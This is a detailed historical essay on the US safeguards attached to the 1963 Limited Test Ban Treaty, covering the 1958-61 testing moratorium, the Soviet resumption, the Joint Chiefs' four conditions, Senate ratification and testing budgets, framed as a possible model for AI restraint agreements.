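# The readiness-to-resume safeguards of the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty and their use as a model for AI restraint agreements

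## What the 1963 treaty banned, and why Washington wanted a way back

The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom agreed in the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty (LTBT) not to set off nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water. They could still test underground. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, accepted the treaty on four conditions, which became Safeguards A, B, C and D. Safeguard C concerned readiness, meaning the people, equipment, sites and plans that a government keeps so that it can resume a banned activity within a stated time. States that agreed to limit some AI development, for instance by pausing training runs above a set size, could have the same doubts about one another's commitment and might want a similar ability to resume.

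### What the tests were for

President John F. Kennedy explained the reasons for testing in a broadcast on 2 March 1962, published by the White House as *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962). Proof tests try out an existing weapon, and development tests try out a new design. The main aim of development tests at the time was more explosive yield per pound, because a lighter warhead is easier to move and protect and leaves room on the missile for decoys. Effects tests, which Kennedy put first, measure what an explosion does to its surroundings or to equipment. The United States was spending heavily on radar, communications and hardened missile sites, and nobody could be sure how much of it a nuclear burst would black out or wreck.

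Only some of this work had to be done in the atmosphere. Kennedy said that development tests would go underground whenever possible, but that the larger explosions could take place only in the atmosphere. The effects that most worried the planners also came from atmospheric bursts. A ban that allows underground tests therefore prevents tests of the biggest devices and the collection of much of the effects data, but leaves work on small devices largely unaffected.

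### Why the ban stopped short of underground tests

*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a documentary history (Burr and Montford, 2003), counts 231 atmospheric tests by the three powers between 1953 and 1958. Public alarm grew over fallout, the radioactive debris from such explosions. The best-known case was a US test at Bikini atoll in the Pacific in March 1954. According to the history in the State Department's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space and Under Water*, the test's designers expected a yield of eight megatons (millions of tons of TNT) and got about 15. The fallout gave radiation sickness to the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and to people on a nearby atoll. A US military analysis that May estimated that contamination was hazardous to human life over about 5,000 square miles.

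Estimates of the wider harm depended on how one counted small doses spread over very many people. The Soviet weapons designer Andrei Sakharov calculated that even a "clean" one-megaton bomb would cause 6,600 deaths worldwide over 8,000 years. The American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience* contrasts this figure with the American physicist Edward Teller's assurances that tests were practically safe. In 2001, a US government study tentatively linked fallout from the 1950s tests to more than 11,000 American cancer deaths.

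Fallout was a reason to ban tests in the air, but the ban did not extend underground because tests there were hard to verify. An explosion in the atmosphere leaves debris that other countries can collect, whereas a contained underground explosion shows up abroad mainly as a tremor, which a small earthquake can also cause. In the summer of 1958 scientists from East and West met in Geneva and concluded that a network of some 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton (a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons. Within months the US government announced that new data from its own underground shots made detection look much harder. Part of that revision was a mistake. As Burr and Montford relate, Air Force analysts had overestimated how often small earthquakes occur in the Soviet Union, and their work was so secret that nobody found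 the error for several years.

Washington's remedy was on-site inspection. An international organisation would send a limited number of teams to the sites of suspicious tremors to determine whether they were earthquakes or explosions. In *Statement by the President on Nuclear Test Inspection*, Kennedy (1962) called this power the most important of all. The dispute then narrowed to how many inspections to allow each year. The United States first asked for 20 and eventually came down to seven, but the Soviet Union would not accept more than three. Its premier, Nikita Khrushchev, suspected espionage, and later wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have found his country in a relatively weak position.

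A compromise in early 1960 would have banned all tests except underground ones too small to identify, defined as those below seismic magnitude 4.75. But American officials equated that magnitude with about 20 kilotons, while Soviet officials equated it with about five. Hopes for a deal collapsed in May, after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and the Paris summit failed.

The remaining option was to ban tests only in the environments that each side could monitor with its own instruments. The Soviet Union rejected an Anglo-American draft of this kind in 1962, but Khrushchev accepted the idea on 2 July 1963, and negotiators in Moscow settled a text in ten days. Kennedy also hoped the treaty would slow the spread of nuclear weapons, above all to China. The limited ban did less to slow that spread than a full ban would have, and it did little to slow the superpowers' own weapons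 programmes. Burr and Montford judge that it helped those programmes by making underground tests routine.

### What the articles say

The three governments signed the treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963. The US Senate consented by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September, and the treaty entered into force on 10 October. It has a preamble and five short articles.

Article I commits each party to prohibit, prevent and not carry out any nuclear weapon test "or any other nuclear explosion" in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water. The quoted phrase covers explosions for peaceful purposes such as digging canals, which an outside observer could not readily tell from weapons tests. Article I also bans any underground explosion that sends radioactive debris beyond the borders of the state that conducts it. Under Article II, an amendment needs a majority of all parties, including all three original parties,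 so each of the three holds a veto. Article III opens the treaty to every state, though France and China never signed.

Article IV gives the treaty unlimited duration, but a party may leave if it believes that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have put its "supreme interests" at risk. The withdrawing party must give all other parties three months' notice.

Only the party that wants to leave judges whether such events have happened. The events need not be a breach by another party, so a test by a country outside the treaty might qualify. The clause does not require the departing state to explain itself, and the treaty creates no inspectorate or commission to hear appeals. Article I forbids explosions but not preparations for them. A government and its rival could therefore both keep ships, aircraft and test islands ready for a return to atmospheric testing without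 breaking the treaty.

### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

American officials read that text with a recent pause in testing in mind. On 22 August 1958, President Dwight Eisenhower offered to suspend US tests for a year from the start of negotiations on 31 October if the Soviet Union did the same. All three powers rushed to finish a last round of tests. Testing stopped after the final Soviet test on 3 November.

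The moratorium rested on separate public statements by the three governments, each with its own reservations, rather than on a signed agreement, and the commitments weakened over time. At the end of December 1959 Eisenhower declared that the United States no longer considered itself bound, though it would give notice before testing. Khrushchev replied the next day that the Soviet Union would not test unless the West did. France, which had made no promise, exploded its first device in February 1960 and its fourth in April 1961. In May 1961 the Soviet government warned that French tests might compel it to resume testing.

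*An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle 1985) is the fullest history of what happened to American test preparations in these years. William Ogle was a senior test scientist at Los Alamos, one of the two US weapons laboratories (the other was Livermore). His book is not neutral, since the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the laboratories and the tests, commissioned it at the suggestion of the man who led its Safeguard C work. But Ogle drew on official files and more than 70 interviews, and he gives specific figures for staff and money.

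The United States cut its Pacific test organisation first. A military body called Joint Task Force 7 ran the tests there, at a proving ground on Eniwetok atoll. By late January 1960 the site had been mothballed, on the understanding that it could be back in use within 12 months. That same month the Defense Department advised that even a 12-month capability was no longer justified, since it did not expect to test in the atmosphere again soon. The AEC planned to cut its contractors at Eniwetok from 450 people to 300, and on 1 July it handed the atoll over to a missile range. The headquarters of the Air Force group that supported the tests shrank from 72 people in September 1958 to 16 by the end of July 1960. Even the Joint Chiefs, who would make readiness a condition of their support for the treaty in 1963, recommended in June 1960 that the task force shrink to a planning group of ten.

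Underground readiness in Nevada lasted a little longer. Early in 1960 the AEC authorised $3.3 million for Livermore to prepare a few tunnel sites, which the laboratory expected to be able to use 40 to 50 days after an order. Los Alamos got $700,000 for drilled holes. Then Eisenhower gave priority to research on detecting other countries' underground tests, without a matching increase in funds. In May the AEC stopped the weapons construction and moved the crews and money to seismic work. Harold Brown of Livermore protested that this would delay any return to testing by as much as six months. The move essentially ended the government's ability to respond to a violation by resuming full-scale underground tests at short notice.

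Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, argued in March 1960 that a return to testing that year was so unlikely that his staff should plan as if it would not happen. He thought this would give them a more sensible programme in the meantime, and that they might lose no more than about ten days if the order to test did come.

By the summer of 1961 the mood had changed, but secrecy hindered efforts to restore readiness. In July the AEC's advisory committee of scientists called preparations to resume testing "seriously inadequate". One member, the physicist Norman Ramsey, wanted the test holes dug even if the work became public, and did not believe this would harm the Geneva talks. The government disagreed, and on 31 July General Austin Betts, who ran the AEC's military programme, told Livermore that his guidance was to do nothing the press could pick up. At the end of August nobody had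 authorised new vertical holes, and the purchase of electrical cable, which soon became a bottleneck, was still only planned.

### The Soviet return, and the 236 days

On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it began on 1 September. John S. Foster, who wrote the foreword to Ogle's book, counted 45 shots in 65 days, 14 of them above a megaton. US estimates of the largest shot's yield ranged from 58 to 63 megatons.

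The best contemporary evidence of how long Moscow had been preparing is the State Department's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), a secret intelligence estimate of 7 September. It judged that the Soviet leaders had probably made the decision in late July, and that contingent preparations at the test sites had been under way for many months before that. The timing of the decision fits later Soviet accounts, in which Khrushchev announced it at a Kremlin meeting in July and only Sakharov openly objected. Neither the estimate nor Kennedy, who also spoke of "many months", gave a date for the start of the preparations. If the estimate is right, the Soviet Union spent part of the moratorium keeping open its own way back to testing. This did not break its promise, which covered only nuclear explosions.

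On 3 September, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed that all three powers give up atmospheric tests immediately. The Soviet Union carried out more tests, and on 5 September Kennedy ordered a return to underground testing.

| Event | Date | Days after first Soviet test |
|---|---|---|
| First Soviet test | 1 September 1961 | 0 |
| Kennedy orders underground tests | 5 September 1961 | 4 |
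| First US underground test | mid-September 1961 | about 14 |
| Kennedy announces preparations for atmospheric tests | 2 November 1961 | 62 |
| Kennedy authorises the atmospheric series | 2 March 1962 | 182 |
| First US atmospheric test of the series | 25 April 1962 | 236 |

The two-week underground response was less impressive than its speed suggests. Betts had told the laboratories that meeting the date mattered more than what they learned from the first shot. The colleagues who finished Ogle's book after his death add that contingency planning contributed little to the speed. Other projects, such as seismic research and work on peaceful explosions, had kept enough skilled people at hand.

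Technical unreadiness accounts for only part of the 236-day gap. On 5 September Kennedy assured Macmillan, in a letter printed in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the United Kingdom* (1961), that he had no early atmospheric tests in mind. About two months of the gap passed before he announced preparations for them. Some of the remaining time was spent finding a test site. The State Department's *List of Documents* for the period includes British correspondence of January 1962 on the use of Christmas Island, in the central Pacific. At the start of September the AEC's general manager had estimated that large overseas tests would need at least three months of preparation. The first shot came nearly six months after Kennedy's announcement, with work going on, in his words, "at full speed". A president in a hurry might have shortened the gap considerably,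 but could hardly have reduced it to weeks for the large weapons.

It is also unclear how much the delay hurt the United States. According to the intelligence estimate, the development tests were very unlikely to yield usable Soviet weapons within the next few months. Kennedy told the public that the Soviet series had not by itself given Moscow superiority. He was worried about the next two or three years, when Soviet laboratories would analyze their new data and prepare another series while American laboratories had no new data to study.

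### What Washington concluded

In his March 1962 address, Kennedy said the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspection. He also said it could not protect itself by accepting one and standing ready to test, because first-rate scientists in a free society would not keep preparing experiments that might never take place. According to the White House text, the government had explored that course thoroughly and "found it impossible of execution". Time's *The Atom Decision to Test* reported in February 1962 that he also wanted any new agreement to include inspection for test preparations as well as for tests.

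Seventeen months later, Kennedy accepted something close to what he had called impossible. The 1963 treaty provided for no inspections, and to win the Chiefs' support, his administration promised to keep the country ready to resume atmospheric tests. This time, the ban covered only tests that were hard to hide, and underground testing would continue, so the scientists would have real experiments to do while they waited.

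The four safeguards follow fairly directly from this history. Safeguard A was a continuing programme of underground tests. Safeguard B was the upkeep of strong weapons laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists. Safeguard C was readiness to resume tests promptly in the environments the treaty closed to testing. Safeguard D was better monitoring and intelligence, to detect violations and follow what other nuclear powers were doing. Ogle's book, which others completed, describes Safeguard C as a concrete reflection of the lesson of the moratorium. The Chiefs had good reason to remember that lesson, since they had helped to wind down the Pacific task force. They asked Kennedy's administration what a party that stops an activity should keep in case the other side does not stop, and the same question applies to any such bargain.

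## Settling the conditions: the Joint Chiefs, the Senate and Kennedy's letter

The Joint Chiefs of Staff still opposed a test ban in the spring of 1963. They told Defense Secretary Robert McNamara in a memorandum of 20 April that the ban then on offer, which also covered underground tests, was not in the national interest (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 1963). They expected Soviet laboratories to cheat by developing tactical weapons and missile defences through underground tests too small for American instruments to detect. The Soviet Union also led in very large bombs, and the Chiefs believed that only "an energetic test program in all environments" could give the United States superiority across the board. A ban limited to the atmosphere, space and the oceans would remove most of the worry about secret underground tests, since those would be legal for both sides, but it would not address the Soviet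 lead in large bombs.

Supporters of a ban were already linking it to readiness. On 27 May, Senators Hubert Humphrey and Thomas Dodd, with 32 co-signers, introduced a resolution asking the administration to try again for a treaty against atmospheric and underwater tests. They also wanted American test facilities kept "in a state of constant readiness" because of the Soviet record of "deceit and bad faith". General Maxwell Taylor, the Chiefs' chairman, expected senators to ask what treaty the Chiefs could accept. According to the Chiefs' official history, *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy, 1961–1964* (Poole 2011), he complained that "we have been against many things but have made no affirmative proposals". His staff tried to draft a positive position but failed. On 12 June the Chiefs agreed that they had found major military shortcomings in every limited ban they had reviewed.

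### A verdict that stayed in the Pentagon

Khrushchev's offer of 2 July made a limited ban likely. A week later the National Security Council met to review Averell Harriman's instructions for the upcoming talks in Moscow. Taylor reported that the Chiefs, as individuals, thought a limited ban was against the national interest, and he asked for a fresh review. McNamara objected that opinion within the government was even more divided than the year before. Secretary of State Dean Rusk said the time for review had passed.

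Kennedy then met privately with Taylor, McNamara and Vice President Lyndon Johnson, and taped the conversation. The John F. Kennedy Presidential Library and Museum's *John F. Kennedy Library releases 1963 Presidential Recording* (2007) includes an extract. Kennedy did not mind officers testifying against a treaty once he had one to defend, and said the hearings "ought to be wide open". But he worried that if the Chiefs met and adopted a joint position while Harriman was negotiating, it would leak, and "we would be in a terrible shape". He thought their separate opinions did less harm. He promised Taylor that the Chiefs would have their "full day in court" before the Senate.

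The Chiefs adopted a joint position a week later but did not send it to McNamara. Kennedy's fear of a leak is a likely reason. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (1963) called a ban of the kind Khrushchev had proposed "militarily disadvantageous" and said that only "overriding nonmilitary considerations" could justify it. Taylor had suggested the milder word "compensating", but General Earle Wheeler of the Army and General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force insisted on "overriding".

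The July memorandum already contained early versions of two safeguards. The Chiefs' criteria for an acceptable ban included continued underground testing and continued readiness to test in the atmosphere. They also wanted the government to treat "reasonable evidence" of a banned test as a violation and to be willing to withdraw over it. They doubted it would, because American experts would first have to agree among themselves, and friendly and neutral governments would then press Washington to overlook the matter.

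Kennedy met the Chiefs on 24 July, the day before the negotiators finished. He assured them that military readiness would not fall, because "the whole situation could turn around in six months". He also asked them to judge the treaty on the broadest considerations, not only military ones. Three days later, Taylor told Rusk that the Chiefs wanted the State Department to answer a list of political questions in writing before they took a position (Taylor 1963, *Letter from Gen. Taylor to Rusk, July 27*). They asked why Moscow wanted the treaty now, how far it would widen the split between the Soviet Union and China, and whether Washington could prove cheating to the world without revealing how it had detected it.

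The Chiefs also questioned the government's leading scientists and its intelligence chief. Norris Bradbury of Los Alamos and two other scientists thought the Soviet Union could make no major advance through secret tests without a substantial risk of detection. John Foster, the director of Livermore, and Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, were less sure. They thought Moscow might find small secret tests in the atmosphere worth the risk, because the tests might reveal weaknesses in American weapons.

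### The statement of 12 August

On 12 August the Chiefs spent the day on a draft by Taylor and then endorsed the treaty. Poole writes that it would be very difficult to find another case of them reversing themselves so abruptly. Taylor later called it the greatest "diplomatic" triumph of his career.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 12* begins with the conditions a limited ban would have to meet. The Soviet Union must not have, or be able to gain, a significant lead in any important area of nuclear weapons that the United States could not overcome under the treaty. Successful cheating must not seriously upset the military balance. Withdrawal must be simple and quick. A treaty that failed either of the first two conditions would have to bring adequate advantages elsewhere.

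The Chiefs themselves acknowledged that the treaty fell short. The United States would not be able to catch up in very large weapons, while the Soviet Union could probably erase the American lead in small tactical weapons by testing underground. Both sides would also be left with gaps in their knowledge of weapons effects that only atmospheric tests could fill. The Chiefs played down these losses. They had never thought the largest bombs important, and catching up in small weapons would strain the Soviet economy.

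Their view of cheating had changed more. In July they had warned of "significant opportunities for cheating" that could bring the Soviet Union military gains. In August they called the likely gains "a relatively minor factor" if adequate safeguards were in place. They were now more concerned that the Soviet Union might suddenly abandon the treaty and begin a large series of atmospheric tests, much as it had ended the moratorium in September 1961.

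The Chiefs judged the treaty's possible political benefits important enough to offset the technical losses. It might deepen the division between Moscow and Beijing, slow the spread of nuclear weapons and reduce tension. The reversal was smaller than it looked, because the July paper had left room for a treaty with strong enough non-military benefits. LeMay told senators on 19 August that the Chiefs had found "a net disadvantage" on military and technical grounds, and that political factors accounted for his support. He denied that the president had put pressure on him.

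The Chiefs then listed the safeguards that would reduce the remaining risks:

- **Safeguard A** called for "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" underground test programmes. These were to add to knowledge and improve weapons in all areas that mattered to the country's future military position.
- **Safeguard B** called for modern nuclear laboratories, with programmes in "theoretical and exploratory nuclear technology" that would attract scientists and keep them at work there.
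- **Safeguard C** called for the facilities and resources to begin atmospheric tests promptly. The government might need them if it judged such tests essential to national security, or if the Soviet Union abrogated the treaty or any of its terms.
- **Safeguard D** called for a better ability, "within feasible and practical limits", to monitor the treaty, detect violations and keep track of Soviet and Chinese nuclear activity.

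In July, underground testing and readiness had been among the criteria for judging a treaty, but in August the Chiefs treated them as related matters, "not as a criterion for the treaty itself". This made agreement much easier, because the United States could meet the conditions on its own, without changing a text that three governments had already signed.

The Chiefs' "most serious reservations" concerned "a euphoria in the West" that they feared would gradually weaken vigilance and the willingness of the United States and its allies to keep paying for defence. The decline of the Pacific test organisation during the moratorium gave them grounds for this fear. The safeguards therefore protected against American neglect as well as Soviet bad faith, and Safeguards A and B would matter even if the Soviet Union never broke the treaty. The Chiefs had also spoken of a need for "the determination"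 to resume atmospheric tests, but Safeguard C covered only the means to do so.

### The Senate asks for standards

Words such as "aggressive" and "promptly" did not commit the administration to anything a senator could check. On 14 August Taylor discussed the safeguards with the Preparedness Investigating Subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee, chaired by John Stennis, a Mississippi Democrat who had spoken in May against a testing moratorium. That day the subcommittee adopted a motion asking the administration how it would maintain each safeguard.

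Taylor and the deputy defense secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, answered on 23 August. Both letters appear in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's hearing record, *AEC Supplemental Authorizing Legislation, Fiscal Year 1964* (1963). Taylor enclosed criteria for judging whether the government's programmes were adequate. Gilpatric included almost identical criteria in his letter, but he wrote "will" where the Chiefs had mostly written "should", which turned military advice into a commitment by the administration. He had consulted the AEC, the Central Intelligence Agency and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency because the safeguards went beyond the Defense Department's responsibilities.

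Under Safeguard A, underground tests would serve as many of the purposes of unrestricted testing as feasible. Their pace would make full use of the existing laboratories, which the government would expand if they proved inadequate. For Safeguard B, Gilpatric promised adequate budgets, modern facilities and research broad enough to retain able people. Safeguard C would have a single plan for all the agencies involved, with target times for resuming each kind of test, from about two months for proof tests to about six for effects tests. The government would also update the plan and check its readiness periodically. Safeguard D had the vaguest standard. The administration would improve detection as far as was "feasible and remunerative", and was still considering specific proposals.

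This was far more exact than the statement of 12 August, and it gave later committees a standard to measure against. But the government would set reaction times within the limits of military requirements and "reasonable costs", so a later administration could accept a longer delay without openly breaking the promise. Taylor wrote that Gilpatric's measures met the Chiefs' requirements as they then foresaw them.

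### Two committees and the case against

The Foreign Relations Committee voted 16 to 1 to recommend the treaty and reported it to the Senate on 3 September. Six days later the Stennis subcommittee published a report, backed by six of its seven members, that warned of "serious, and perhaps formidable, military and technical disadvantages". The Federation of American Scientists supported the treaty, and *Senate Approves Test Ban* (1963), in its FAS Newsletter, noted that the subcommittee's report quoted only three American generals and a Soviet marshal.

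The subcommittee's report dealt with military and technical effects, on which LeMay had also found a net disadvantage. The Foreign Relations Committee heard evidence on politics as well, so much of the disagreement was about whether uncertain political benefits could make up for the loss of test data.

On 6 September, two weeks after Gilpatric had answered his subcommittee, Stennis explained his own position in a speech printed in the Congressional Record's *Interim Report on Military and Technical Implications of the Partial Test Ban* (1963). He had wanted to know whether the United States needed atmospheric tests to build a missile defence, to get its missiles through a Soviet one, and to ensure its missiles could survive a surprise attack. The evidence had alarmed him, and he would vote against the treaty. The safeguards could not have satisfied him, because they would supply no atmospheric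 data while the United States kept the treaty.

McNamara and several scientists disputed the need for those data. Harold Brown, the Pentagon's director of research, told senators that the main problems of missile defence were finding, tracking and hitting incoming warheads, and that most of this had little to do with further nuclear tests. McNamara argued that cautious design, wide dispersal and large numbers of missiles would make up for uncertainty about how well any one site would survive. He believed Soviet planners were at least as uncertain.

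Edward Teller, the treaty's best-known scientific opponent, doubted that any degree of readiness would be enough. He described a scenario in which the Soviet Union had already installed a missile defence and needed only to prove that it worked. It could abandon the treaty in a day and set off 100 or 500 explosions in the following week, while the United States would be lucky to begin meaningful tests within three months. George Kistiakowsky, a former presidential science adviser, pointed out that a typical weapon system takes three to eight years to develop, so a short delay in testing would matter little. His point holds for new weapons but does not fully answer Teller's scenario, in which the system already exists. However, Teller's scenario required the Soviet Union to test far faster than it had in its 1961 series.

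Other opponents wanted concessions from Moscow. Senator Barry Goldwater demanded that Soviet troops leave Cuba as a condition of the treaty. When Democrats pressed him, according to Time's *The Congress*, he admitted that he would vote no even if the troops left. Senator John Tower proposed delaying the treaty until the original parties had added on-site inspections. The Senate rejected his proposal by 76 votes to 16 on 23 September, according to Voteview's record of Senate Vote 129 (1963).

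### What Kennedy promised

On 9 September the Senate's Democratic and Republican leaders, Mike Mansfield and Everett Dirksen, visited Kennedy and suggested that he clarify his policy in writing. He dated his reply 10 September, and the White House released it the next day. In *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views* (Kennedy, 1963), he gave "unqualified and unequivocal assurances" on eight points, which he described as a restatement of what his officials had already told the committees. Four of the points corresponded to the Chiefs' safeguards, though not word for word.

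| Safeguard | Kennedy's version | Main differences from the Chiefs' text |
|---|---|---|
| A: underground tests | Assurance 1: testing "vigorously and diligently carried forward" | Adds a promise of staff, equipment and funds; omits the aim of improving weapons in all important areas; foresees an end to testing under a wider treaty |
| B: laboratories | Assurance 7: "strong weapons laboratories in a vigorous program of weapons development" | Omits exploratory research and the aim of attracting scientists; adds a promise of forces able to retaliate after a surprise attack |
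| C: readiness | Assurance 2: "a posture of readiness to resume testing" in the banned environments | Covers space and the oceans as well as the atmosphere; omits "promptly", the facilities and resources, and resumption for reasons other than a breach |
| D: monitoring | Assurance 3: detection facilities "expanded and improved as required" | Omits the tracking of Soviet and Chinese programmes; omits the limit of what is feasible and practical |

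The change to Safeguard C was the most important. The Chiefs had asked for the physical means to begin tests promptly, but Kennedy promised a "posture" and said that the United States kept the right to resume atmospheric tests "forthwith" if the Soviet Union broke the treaty by testing. That right would be of little use to a government that needed six months to prepare, and Kennedy gave no reaction times. Gilpatric's letter gave them and included the promise of periodic checks. Since Kennedy said he was restating earlier commitments, his letter is best read with Gilpatric's, which is more specific.

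The other four assurances answered particular objections and had little to do with the Chiefs' conditions. At former president Eisenhower's suggestion, Kennedy confirmed that the treaty did not restrict the use of nuclear weapons in war. He promised to act if anyone used Cuba to get round the treaty. He also said that signing a treaty alongside East Germany did not mean recognising it as a state, and he promised to continue work on peaceful nuclear explosions. In a debate printed in the Congressional Record's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, J. William Fulbright, chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, cited the letter when a colleague asked about using nuclear weapons in war.

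### Promises outside the treaty

The safeguards were promises by the American executive to the American legislature. Neither they nor Kennedy's assurances were part of the agreement with Moscow. In his August message to the Senate, excerpted in Time's *To Govern Is to Choose*, Kennedy had said that "this treaty is the whole agreement" and that his negotiators had made no other understanding. The safeguards required no Soviet action or consent because the treaty already allowed underground tests, weapons laboratories, preparations to resume testing, and monitoring. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2009) describes such safeguards as unilateral steps consistent with a treaty.

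Tower's proposal would have sent the negotiators back to Moscow to argue about on-site inspections again. The safeguards instead gave worried senators something in return for their votes without reopening the negotiations.

But a later president could drop the promises. Senator Joseph Biden made this point in 1999 about a similar list from President Clinton, which he called mere statements of policy that could not bind future presidents. He wanted the Senate to write the conditions into its own resolution approving the treaty then before it. In 1963 the problem arose almost at once, because Kennedy died within eleven weeks of signing his letter. After that, the promises depended on whether later presidents wished to keep them, whether Congress funded them and whether anyone checked that they were being kept.

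At first it was not clear who would check that the safeguards were carried out. At a hearing on 31 October, Representative Craig Hosmer said he assumed that the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy would oversee them for Congress. The AEC and the Defense Department shared the work, and Hosmer did not know whether anyone was in charge of all of it.

### Supporters who disliked the price

Some of the treaty's supporters thought the administration was promising too much. Almost nobody at the hearings questioned the need for safeguards, according to the FAS Newsletter, but the discussion grew so intense that several witnesses said the treaty might speed up the arms race. They had some reason to worry, since Gilpatric had told the Senate that the underground programme would grow beyond what the government had planned for that year. The *New York Times* reminded its readers that the treaty was not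 supposed to accelerate the arms race again.

Most of the technical witnesses thought this outcome was avoidable. The treaty would still rule out some developments, such as tests of very large weapons, and some witnesses suggested that the ban did not by itself require much more work in other areas. Other supporters took readiness for granted. Senator Frank Church, who had proposed an atmospheric ban as early as 1959, said in a speech printed in the Congressional Record (1963) that the country must remain prepared to resume testing if the Russians defaulted.

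The supporters worried most about Safeguard A, which promised a vigorous programme of the tests that a full ban would end. Kennedy said the programme would continue only until a wider treaty became possible, but it would also give laboratories, contractors and military planners a reason to oppose one. Readiness under Safeguard C posed less of this problem because it funded preparations rather than more explosions.

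### Did the safeguards win the vote?

The Senate approved the treaty on 24 September by 80 votes to 19. The Congressional Research Service calls Kennedy's assurances "instrumental" in winning Dirksen's support and, through it, the Senate's. The timing makes this less certain. A wire report, The Press' *Test-Ban Treaty* (1963), shows that Dirksen announced his support on 9 September, the day Kennedy agreed to write the letter and before he had sent it. Dirksen and Mansfield were already predicting a two-thirds majority, and Dirksen said the letter would be "extremely helpful" in calming other senators. Time reported that Dirksen had overcome his "grave doubts" and that he and Mansfield had asked for the letter to reassure others. Kennedy's promise to write may have been a condition of Dirksen's support, or Dirksen may have already decided and wanted a letter to show his colleagues.

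*JFK's arms control treaty still major milestone* (2013), a column in a local newspaper, The Daily Item, gives a rival explanation, in which Kennedy won Dirksen over by agreeing to drop an investigation of Sherman Adams, who had been Eisenhower's chief of staff. This is weak evidence, because the column appeared 50 years after the event and neither of the 1963 press reports mentions such a deal.

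The clearest evidence that the safeguards swayed a senator comes from J. Glenn Beall, a Maryland Republican on the Armed Services Committee. He and some colleagues had asked the administration for details, and on 11 September, according to the Congressional Record, he told the Senate that the reply had assured him the country could maintain its deterrent within the treaty's limits. He expected the Soviet Union to break the treaty when it suited them, but said he would vote yes "with more hope than trust". Even Beall gave other reasons for his vote, including the effect rejection would have on the 88 other nations that had signed.

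Others weighed the same assurances differently. One reluctant supporter acknowledged them on 6 September but said more about the damage that rejecting the treaty would do to America's moral standing. He complained that other countries' rush to sign had "blackjacked" the United States into approval. Len Jordan of Idaho, who had called himself "uncommitted", studied the testimony and announced in *The Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, published in the Congressional Record, that he would vote no with great reluctance.

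With 99 senators voting, the treaty needed 66 votes, so 15 of its 80 supporters would have had to change sides to defeat it. The speeches contain good evidence of only one or two senators whom the safeguards helped to persuade. Thirty-four senators, including Humphrey and Dodd, had put their names to the May resolution in favour of a similar ban. In June William Foster, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had predicted that it would be "tough" but that the Senate would approve a treaty (Meisler, 1963, *Foster Believes Senators Would Ratify Test-Ban Pact*). His position gave him reason to sound confident, but the final margin supported his prediction.

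The safeguards probably mattered more through their effect on the Joint Chiefs. Smith (1963) noted in *Summary Record of NSC Standing Group Meeting No. 11, July 30* that officials planning the ratification campaign all agreed that it was important to give the Senate military views of the treaty. Poole credits the Chiefs' testimony with removing remaining doubts. If the Chiefs had given the Senate their July paper, Stennis would have had the country's most senior officers on his side, and he might have been able to get 15 votes. In August the Chiefs wrote that they could accept the treaty's risks "if adequate safeguards are established". They might have accepted the treaty without that condition, since Kennedy had asked them to look beyond military factors and they valued the political gains. But the safeguards allowed them to support the treaty without withdrawing most of what they had said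 against it.

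## Keeping permitted work going: underground tests and laboratories

The treaty allowed everything that Safeguards A and B called for, so the administration could start on both before the Senate voted. The AEC began drafting a bill for new laboratory buildings on 21 August 1963, two days before Taylor and Gilpatric sent their letters. It also rewrote its test budget for fiscal 1964 (July 1963 to June 1964). On 31 October a subcommittee of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, through which Congress oversaw the AEC, questioned officials about both plans in a closed hearing. The committee later published the testimony with the secret passages removed.

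### A pace set by the laboratories

Taylor said that underground tests under Safeguard A should achieve as many of the aims of unrestricted testing as feasible, as fast as the laboratories could manage. He also said that the programme should be ongoing, so that nuclear technology advanced at "the highest practicable rate", and that the government should not limit the type or size of tests more strictly than the spirit of the treaty required.

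The last standard guarded against a gradual decline. Taylor's wording discouraged a cautious administration from rejecting larger or shallower tests in order to stay well within the treaty's limit on debris crossing borders.

None of the standards referred to a number of tests, a maximum cost or the pace of Soviet testing. The only limit was what the laboratories could handle, and Safeguard B was meant to improve them. The two safeguards together could therefore expand the testing programme, since a better-equipped laboratory could carry out more tests and, by Taylor's standard, should.

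Safeguard B promised adequate budgets and modern facilities for a large network of laboratories. By mid-1963 the government had invested about $466 million in Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, the laboratory in Albuquerque that engineered the non-nuclear parts of weapons. It had invested another $153 million in seven Defense Department laboratories that studied weapons effects.

### The underground budget

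The AEC raised its fiscal 1964 estimate for underground tests and the laboratories' part in them from $88.0 million to $130.6 million. Nearly all of the extra $42.6 million was for work in Nevada. Spending on test construction there rose from $25.7 million to $51.2 million, and the AEC added $10 million for equipment to study weapons effects underground, which the original budget had not funded. The laboratories' share rose by only $1.2 million. The AEC did not ask Congress for new operating money, because it could use funds left over from the previous year and savings from later uranium deliveries.

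In written answers after the hearing, the AEC's general manager told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that the increased budget would bring underground testing back to roughly its fiscal 1963 level. Most of the programme's growth had come in fiscal 1962, after the Soviet Union resumed testing, when its cost rose from about $8 million to almost $100 million within eight to ten months. Safeguard A therefore reversed a planned cut of about a third to an already large programme. The government had drawn up that cut when it still expected to hold another series of atmospheric tests in the Pacific.

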